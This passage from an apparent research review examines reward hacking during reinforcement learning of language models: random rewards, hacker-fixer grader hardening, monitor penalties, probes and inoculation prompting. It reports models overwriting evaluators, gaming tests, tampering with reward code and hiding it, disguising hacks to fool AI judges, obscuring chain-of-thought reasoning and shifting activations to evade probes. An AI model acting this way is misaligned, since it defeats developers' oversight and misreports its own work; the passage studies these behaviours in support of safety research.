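One objection to *Spurious Rewards* is that the model had seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of them word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a repeat of the *Spurious Rewards* experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave unstable and inconsistent results.

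Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also note that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, report lower starting scores than official or standardized evaluations of the same models, which makes later gains look larger. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the model was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its initial score. Some of the 21.4-point gain may therefore come from ability that a better prompt would have brought out without training.

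Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, accept that random rewards can help but reject clipping as the reason. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its effect on the update was at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped part's. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also saw gains in a strong model derived from Llama, while a smaller Qwen model that had probably seen the test problems did not make similar gains.

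Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If $n$ of $G$ attempts are correct, they calculate the average loss of useful signal as

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The same expression gives the total signal that a perfect grader would have supplied, so random rewards lose all of it in both cases. The loss is smaller for the stronger model because a perfect grader would have given it less signal. This may explain why a strong model's scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

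Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards could also help on synthetic problems, so memorized test questions can't be the whole explanation. They trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully chosen data.

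| Source of the responses | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 points |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 points |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 points |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 points |

The later version gained more each time, so the outcome depends on the model as well as on which responses earn reward. The best runs are unrepresentative. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain, so the other 15 runs barely improved on average. That looks more like drift than a steady push. The average gain of 13.7 points in the last row is harder to attribute to one lucky run.

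The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues trained an even later version on questions made of random tokens, again with random rewards. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never went above 23% when they removed it. They think the instruction brings out useful behaviour that some random updates happen to strengthen.

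The cause is still in dispute, and Shao and colleagues warn in the 2026 version of their paper that gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in ability. For reasoning about graders, the change in habits matters more than the change in scores. The share of responses containing Python code rose from 65% to more than 90%, even though writing code earned no more reward, on average, than leaving it out. So a rise in reasoning about the grader does not prove that the reasoning earns more reward. A rise that appears in several models and training runs is much better evidence, because the effects of random rewards differ so much from model to model.

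### Hacking after training only on honest solutions

Training can also reinforce thoughts about the grader that do nothing for the result. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to teach a model to hack by training it only on honest solutions. (Turner is the author of *Reward is not the optimization target*.)

They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program needed a special case for the wrong one, and the researchers counted any such program as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

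1. They generated solutions with an extra instruction, which told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and said it would get no reward otherwise. The model hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept only honest ones. An AI judge removed the hacks, and a manual check caught two or three more. This left 146 solutions.
3. They trained the model to imitate these solutions, including the reasoning, but removed the extra instruction from the prompts.

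After training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers instead kept the extra instruction in the prompts and trained on the same honest solutions, the model hacked less often than before training. So the honest solutions increased hacking only when the researchers removed the instruction from the training prompts.

The model's reasoning offers a likely explanation. The model mentioned the tests in its reasoning for 50% of the 146 solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered working around the wrong test, but decided to start with the correct logic and wrote a correct one-line program.

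Imitation, like GRPO, reinforces a thought about a workaround along with the correct program that follows it. The model already wrote honest programs most of the time, so it had little to learn from the final answers. But without the extra instruction, it would rarely have thought so much about the tests. One commenter suggested that training therefore changed the model's reasoning more than its answers, and that the model then hacked more because its answers tend to follow its reasoning.

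The researchers also considered *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that don't openly express it. This seems to work best when the two models share an origin. To test this explanation, they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, though, the final rate was higher than when the researchers kept the extra instruction in the training prompts. Subliminal learning probably can't explain all of this, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini itself.

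Training on the programs without the reasoning would be a more direct check. If hacking still rose, thoughts about the tests couldn't be the cause. Several commenters proposed this, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable but had not done it.

The experiment differs from reinforcement learning with a perfect grader because Azarbal and colleagues threw the hacks away, which left nothing in the training data to count against thinking about the tests. A perfect grader would instead give each hack a reward of 0 and each honest attempt a reward of 1. Suppose that of 100 attempts with the extra instruction, 28 are hacks that all mention the tests, and half of the 72 honest attempts mention them too. The 64 attempts that mention the tests would then get an average reward of 36/64, or 0.56, while the other 36 would get 1. With a reward gap of −0.44, GRPO would discourage thinking about the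 tests.

They say their procedure is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today, and they tested it only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model think more about hacking could make it hack more, however well the grader detects hacks.

Something similar can happen in ordinary reinforcement learning, at least when the grader has a loophole. *Steering RL Training* describes a small Qwen model that could overwrite the function that evaluated its code. The model learned to do this within about 100 steps of GRPO, and eventually tried to in nearly every attempt, even when its solution was correct. Overwriting the function added nothing to the reward of those correct attempts, but GRPO still reinforced it because the attempts had a positive advantage.

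## Do better graders remove the selection pressure?

Better graders reduce the selection pressure but don't remove it. Developers have repaired graders and sharply cut the success rate of simple exploits, in one case to zero. But attackers who can read a repaired grader's code still get past it most of the time, and a model can gain reward by reasoning about the grader even when the grader makes no mistakes.

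### Closing loopholes in coding tasks

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, repaired graders automatically. They first moved each grader into a separate sandbox that received only the agent's finished files, so the agent could no longer edit the tests. Then they ran two AI agents in a loop. The *hacker* read the grader's code and tried to pass without doing the task, and the *fixer* patched any hole the hacker found. The researchers kept a patch only if a reviewing model approved it, known honest solutions still passed, and a new agent could still solve the task. The hacker then attacked the patched grader.

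The hacker and fixer ran on weaker OpenAI models. To test whether the repairs held against a stronger model, the researchers told Claude Opus 5 to hack the tasks, with and without access to the grader's code.

| Task set | Hacks succeed without the code | Hacks succeed with the code | Honest attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
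| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
| SETA (automatically generated command-line tasks) | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |

Without the checks on each patch, hacks that used the code succeeded slightly less often on Terminal Bench (57.5%), but honest success fell to 71.2%. Patches this strict replace false positives with false negatives, which can also reward reasoning about the grader.

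A similar loop in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) cut unaided attacks on Terminal Bench from 39% to 17%, but it cut attacks based on documented exploits only from 50% to 39%. Simpler measures can also work. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the environments in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, with no loss of task success.

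Manual repair is slow. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours cleaning up a set of 731 coding tasks. According to Rajan, they repaired or retired 480 of them, which averages about 50 minutes each. Rajan's attacker still broke 23 of the 100 tasks it tried from the repaired set.

Repairs by language models are much cheaper but need checking. Gupta and Joshi cite Rajan's claim to have repaired 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60. Rajan later found that three of the 11 had never been hackable, and that an AI judge had been deciding whether the repairs worked. In one run the judge marked seven of the other eight tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests against the exploits, only one had been repaired. Rajan now requires each new test to pass the correct fix and fail the wrong one, and has produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set.

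Developers can get much of the benefit without repairing every task. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites in the experiment with leaky Python tests removed about half of the reward that went to wrong programs.

### Sturdier checkers and judges

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so one fix is to have a small language model recheck them. *TinyV* does this only when the ordinary checker rejects an answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. However, replacing Math-Verify with a much more accurate classifier added only 0.8 points.

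AI judges need protection against accepting answers they should reject. Li, Wu and Liu's fine-tuned judge prevented every collapse in their training runs, but when they searched again for strings that would fool it, they found some that worked on 8.75% to 31% of questions.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each accept an exploit 10% of the time and err independently, a majority accepts it 2.8% of the time. If they always err together, a majority still accepts it 10% of the time. In the study where nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Another method stopped two of the empty "master key" responses. Neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning.

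Gupta and Joshi find that researchers have tested almost every repair against only one kind of error. For example, correcting for a known error rate helps when the errors are random, but it failed when wrong answer keys matched the model's own mistakes, even though the correction used the true error rates. Only seven of the 58 studies in their survey tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each covered one task or a few models.

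### Repairs in the middle of a training run

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which developers repaired graders while the model was learning to exploit them. They trained the 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. They audited the agents' work every one to three days and made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments. The most common problem, in 60 environments, was that the agent could see part of the reference answer, often in an error message or feedback on a failed attempt.

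When one shortcut was closed, agents often found another. In OpenSWE, a set of software repair tasks, agents had been able to find the official fix in the project's version history. After the researchers removed it, agents in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Honest work earned so little on these tasks that one remaining shortcut was enough to preserve nearly all of the gain from cheating.

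In a second case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The grader renamed variables and changed the spacing in its test programs to catch lookup tables. One agent ignored names and spacing when it looked up each program in its table, so it matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Deeper alterations made the table miss 98.6% of the time, but Zarov and colleagues consider using new programs for every test to be the only complete fix.

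They conclude that developers should fix the underlying property instead of each symptom. For example, a grader that checks whether a program was written from scratch blocks many tricks at once. But some of their own defences blocked honest programs. They had to correct such faults, or results the grader had hidden, in 23 environments.

### Penalizing the visible reasoning

Developers can leave a loophole open and penalize models for using it, instead of closing it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this approach in coding environments, using a language model to monitor the chain of thought for signs of hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites the study as showing that these penalties can fail to stop the hacking and can teach the model to obscure its reasoning.

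To see why, suppose the tests give a reward of 1 to any program that passes, including a hack, and the monitor subtracts 1 when the reasoning reveals a plan to hack.

| Attempt | Tests | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack, with the plan written out | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hack, with no plan in the reasoning | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training now favours hacks without a written plan, because the penalty applies to the plan while the tests still reward the hack. If the developers repaired the tests, no hack would earn a positive reward, with or without a written plan, so the model would gain nothing by hiding the plan.

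After such training, a model may write less reasoning about the tests but still think about them as much as before. Wong and colleagues also cite evidence that penalizing only the output can make the chain of thought less honest.

Wong and colleagues trained a small Qwen model that wrote no chain of thought, so their monitors judged its programs or its activations. The model could hack by redefining the function that ran the tests. With a basic monitor of either kind, most training runs still ended in hacking. Against an AI judge, the model learned to make its hacks look legitimate. It followed 29% of them with an explanation, compared with 5% without the judge, and 21% printed labelled test cases, also up from 5%. These tricks also worked on judges the model had never trained against, and three of those judges lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy.

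A monitor with random errors did much better. The researchers simulated one by flipping 10% of the true verdicts. In this environment a program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, and the standard penalty is also 3. A hack is caught 90% of the time, so it earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt, with a 35% chance of success and a 10% chance of an undeserved penalty, averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

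On the same figures, hacking would again earn more reward than honest work if the monitor's accuracy fell below about 83%. So an imperfect monitor can still make honest work the better choice, provided the model can't learn to cause the monitor's errors. Real judges and probes with similar accuracy before training did worse because the model could learn to cause their errors.

Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest, where the untrained model already solved about half the problems. Changing the mix of tasks can therefore reduce the pressure even if the grader stays the same.

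### A fixed grader facing a better model

A grader that works well at the start of training may not keep working as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of language models that checked answers without a reference solution. As the models producing the answers got stronger, one checker's *true-negative rate*, the share of wrong answers it rejected, fell from 68% to 17%. This is probably because a strong model's mistakes look more like correct work.

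That study compared different models and involved no reinforcement learning, but there is some evidence of the same effect during training. When one group trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge, the answers failed to meet 39% of newly credited criteria at first and 65% later. The share did not show this trend with a strong judge.

The best reply is that a better model also gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 30% to 90% while the grader's false-positive rate rises from 0.32 to 0.83, as in the checker study. Wrong answers that the grader accepts add 0.70 × 0.32 = 0.22 to the average reward at first, but only 0.10 × 0.83 = 0.08 at the end.

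This reply is weaker if developers keep adding harder tasks, as they usually do, because the model's accuracy may never get that high. Developers would then have to improve the grader too. Zeng and colleagues' results are encouraging because repairs by weaker models held up reasonably well against a stronger one. But they have not yet tested repaired graders in a training run, and they suggest continuing the repairs as the model learns.

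### The flaws that are left

Repairs are likely to remove the most obvious flaws first, and Zeng and colleagues' results fit this. Before the repairs, reading the grader's code raised Opus 5's success rate on KernelBench by only 5 points, because nearly every attack worked without it. After the repairs, reading the code raised the rate from zero to 81%. On Terminal Bench, the advantage grew from 29 points to 51.

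One Terminal Bench task shows how specialized the remaining attacks can be. The task was to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy software library. After the fixer protected the tests from tampering, the hacker disabled the function that the tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, and the hacker overwrote that too. Simpler tricks also worked later, including skipping tests and exiting early, until the fixer required every test to run. So repairs can leave simple flaws as well as ones that take careful reasoning to find.

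Both sets of attackers were trying to hack, so the comparison measures the value of knowing the code, not the value of thinking about the grader. A model in training usually can't read the code and might never find these flaws. But if it does, it will probably find them by working out what the grader checks.

Suppose a grader has flaws on 40% of tasks. A model with a simple reflex can exploit the flaws on 35% of tasks, but exploiting those on the other 5% requires reasoning about the grader. If developers repair every flaw the reflex could exploit, hacking falls from 40% of tasks to 5%, and every remaining hack comes from reasoning about the grader. That reasoning still earns as much extra reward over the reflex alone as it did before the repair.

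Even so, that reward may be too small to matter. In the earlier illustration, where each exploited task gains 0.40, exploiting 5% of tasks adds an average of 0.02 per task. That is less than the 0.05 lost per task by thinking about the grader every time. If nothing else makes that thinking useful, training will discourage it.

A model that first checks quickly for flaws could still earn more reward by reasoning about the grader, because its threshold was only about 2.7% of tasks. Repairs could therefore train a model to reason about graders only on tasks that look exploitable. Developers may find this harder to notice, since the reasoning would be rare in a random sample of transcripts.

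### Habits that survive the repair

By the time developers repair a grader, the model may already have learned to think about it. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) is an early study of how hard such tendencies are to remove. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, which it had never had in training.

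The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid the tampering. A model that had not done the cheating tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the first model to stop flattering users made tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it. The test was artificial, because the researchers had told the model it was in training and given it a private space to plan, and tampering was rare even then. The result still shows that correcting the cheating developers can see may leave related behaviour in place.

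In newer arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, flawed graders rewarded words such as "Certainly". According to Gupta and Joshi, the researchers replaced the flawed grader with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect grader every tenth step turned a permanent stall in accuracy into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger word, because a perfect grader accepts correct answers whether or not they contain it.

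Højmark and colleagues likewise argue that training cannot penalize a reward-seeking model's motive when the model behaves exactly as its developers want. They also cite preliminary evidence that alignment training generalized worse when a model was more aware of its graders. Such a model may learn which behaviour graders reward in particular settings without changing what it is trying to do.

However, thinking about a repaired grader usually has some disadvantage, if only a few extra tokens, and even a small disadvantage will eventually remove a habit, though it may take a long time. In the replicator equation, a habit that spread in 138 time units with a reward advantage of 0.05 would take 690 units to fade if a repair turned that advantage into a disadvantage of 0.01.

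It is therefore better to repair a grader before training than halfway through. Developers should also check any transcripts the model is trained to imitate before reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Countdown-Code* in which researchers first trained six models to imitate transcripts, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Removing the hacks from the transcripts prevented the hacking that models had learned from them.

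### Rewarding what the grader can see

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects more generally that any reward that depends on observed behaviour favours not getting caught. If a model does something bad and the grader misses it, training reinforces the bad action just as it would a good one. A better grader catches more bad actions, but it may still teach the model to hide them rather than avoid them.

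Suppose misbehaving adds 0.3 to the reward when the grader misses it and subtracts 1 when the grader catches it. If the grader catches half of all cases, a model that always misbehaves loses 0.35 per task on average. A model that can tell which half the grader will miss, and misbehaves only there, gains 0.15 per task on average. A model that predicts the grader more accurately can gain more from misbehaving.

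Redwood Research describes how this could get worse over several rounds of training. Developers notice some misbehaviour and train against it, and the models that do best are those that still pursue reward but look well behaved whenever developers inspect them. Repeating this selection might favour models with longer-term aims, because they have more reason to wait.

There are two good replies to this objection. First, it depends on the model being able to predict what the grader will miss, so it weakens as graders improve or as their misses become harder to predict. In the example, if the model can't tell which half the grader will miss, honesty still scores best. Second, like Cotra's argument about the training game, the objection is about which strategy would score highest, and training may never find that strategy.

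Developers could also reward how a model reaches its decisions as well as what it does. Redwood Research suggests using interpretability tools or the chain of thought, whose errors should differ from those of ordinary graders, but warns that such oversight may be weak and that models may learn to satisfy it without really changing. Wong and colleagues saw something like this when they penalized the Qwen model using a probe of its activations. The model first found hacks that the probe already missed, and later its activations shifted so that the probe missed more. When the researchers dropped flagged attempts from training instead of penalizing them, the activations no longer shifted, but the model still learned to hack in some runs.

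Gupta and Joshi cite a more successful experiment with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that could overwrite its own evaluator. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with taking shortcuts and reduced the advantage of attempts that scored high on it. The hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems the model actually solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

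### Changing what the model learns from a flawed grader

Two other methods leave the grader's errors in place and change the prompts instead. With *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, or even ask it to, and remove that instruction afterwards. The grader still rewards hacks, but the model is following its instructions when it hacks. Developers hope it therefore learns to hack when asked to, rather than whenever possible. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* explains this as moving the cues for bad behaviour out of the prompts the model will normally receive.

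*Recontextualisation* uses different prompts for the two stages of a training step. The model makes its attempts under a prompt that discourages hacking, and developers then train the model on those attempts as if the prompt had allowed hacking. Azarbal and colleagues, who introduced the method, report that it reduces the exploitation of flawed training signals without changing the signals. In their earlier experiment with honest solutions, they did nearly the opposite. Before training, they removed an instruction that encouraged special cases, and hacking increased.

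| Method | Prompt while the model makes its attempts | Prompt in the training update | Expected hacking during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Neutral | Neutral | Depends on the grader's flaws |
| Inoculation prompting | Allows or requests hacking | The same | High |
| Recontextualisation | Discourages hacking | Allows hacking | Lower |

*Countdown-Code* gives a clear example of inoculation. It trained two Qwen models on prompts that included an instruction about the loophole, and both hacked in nearly 100% of attempts. Without the instruction at test time, hacking almost disappeared.

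Anthropic tested inoculation prompting in a more realistic setting in November 2025, using coding environments from its production training. According to Zarov and colleagues, models that learned to hack there went on to misbehave more broadly, for example by pretending to be aligned and sabotaging work. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the method can partly prevent this, because a model with permission to hack isn't acting against its developers by hacking. They also cite newer work in which the method still led to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

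The bad behaviour may still be there and reappear under prompts like the ones used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment behind such triggers. The *Countdown-Code* models are a simple case, since they behaved well without the instruction and hacked almost every time with it. Redwood Research suggests adding a smaller amount of training without the instruction, on tasks where developers are most confident in the grader, so that the model directly practises behaving well under normal prompts.

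The two methods probably affect grader-directed reasoning differently. Inoculation prompting doesn't remove the reward gap, so a model that finds more loopholes by thinking about the tests will still earn more reward during training, and the instruction gives it a reason to look for them. If the method works, the model will reason this way when given the instruction and rarely without it. But *Countdown-Code* reports a hacking rate, and a model could stop hacking while thinking about its grader as much as before.

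Recontextualisation should leave fewer successful hacks for training to reinforce, and fewer of the thoughts that lead to them. But a prompt such as "don't write special cases for the tests" draws attention to the tests, so the model might think about them more in the attempts that developers train on. Researchers could test whether either method makes a model less responsive to its grader by using contrastive documents like those Højmark and colleagues used on o3, and comparing the grader gap after training with and without the changed prompts.
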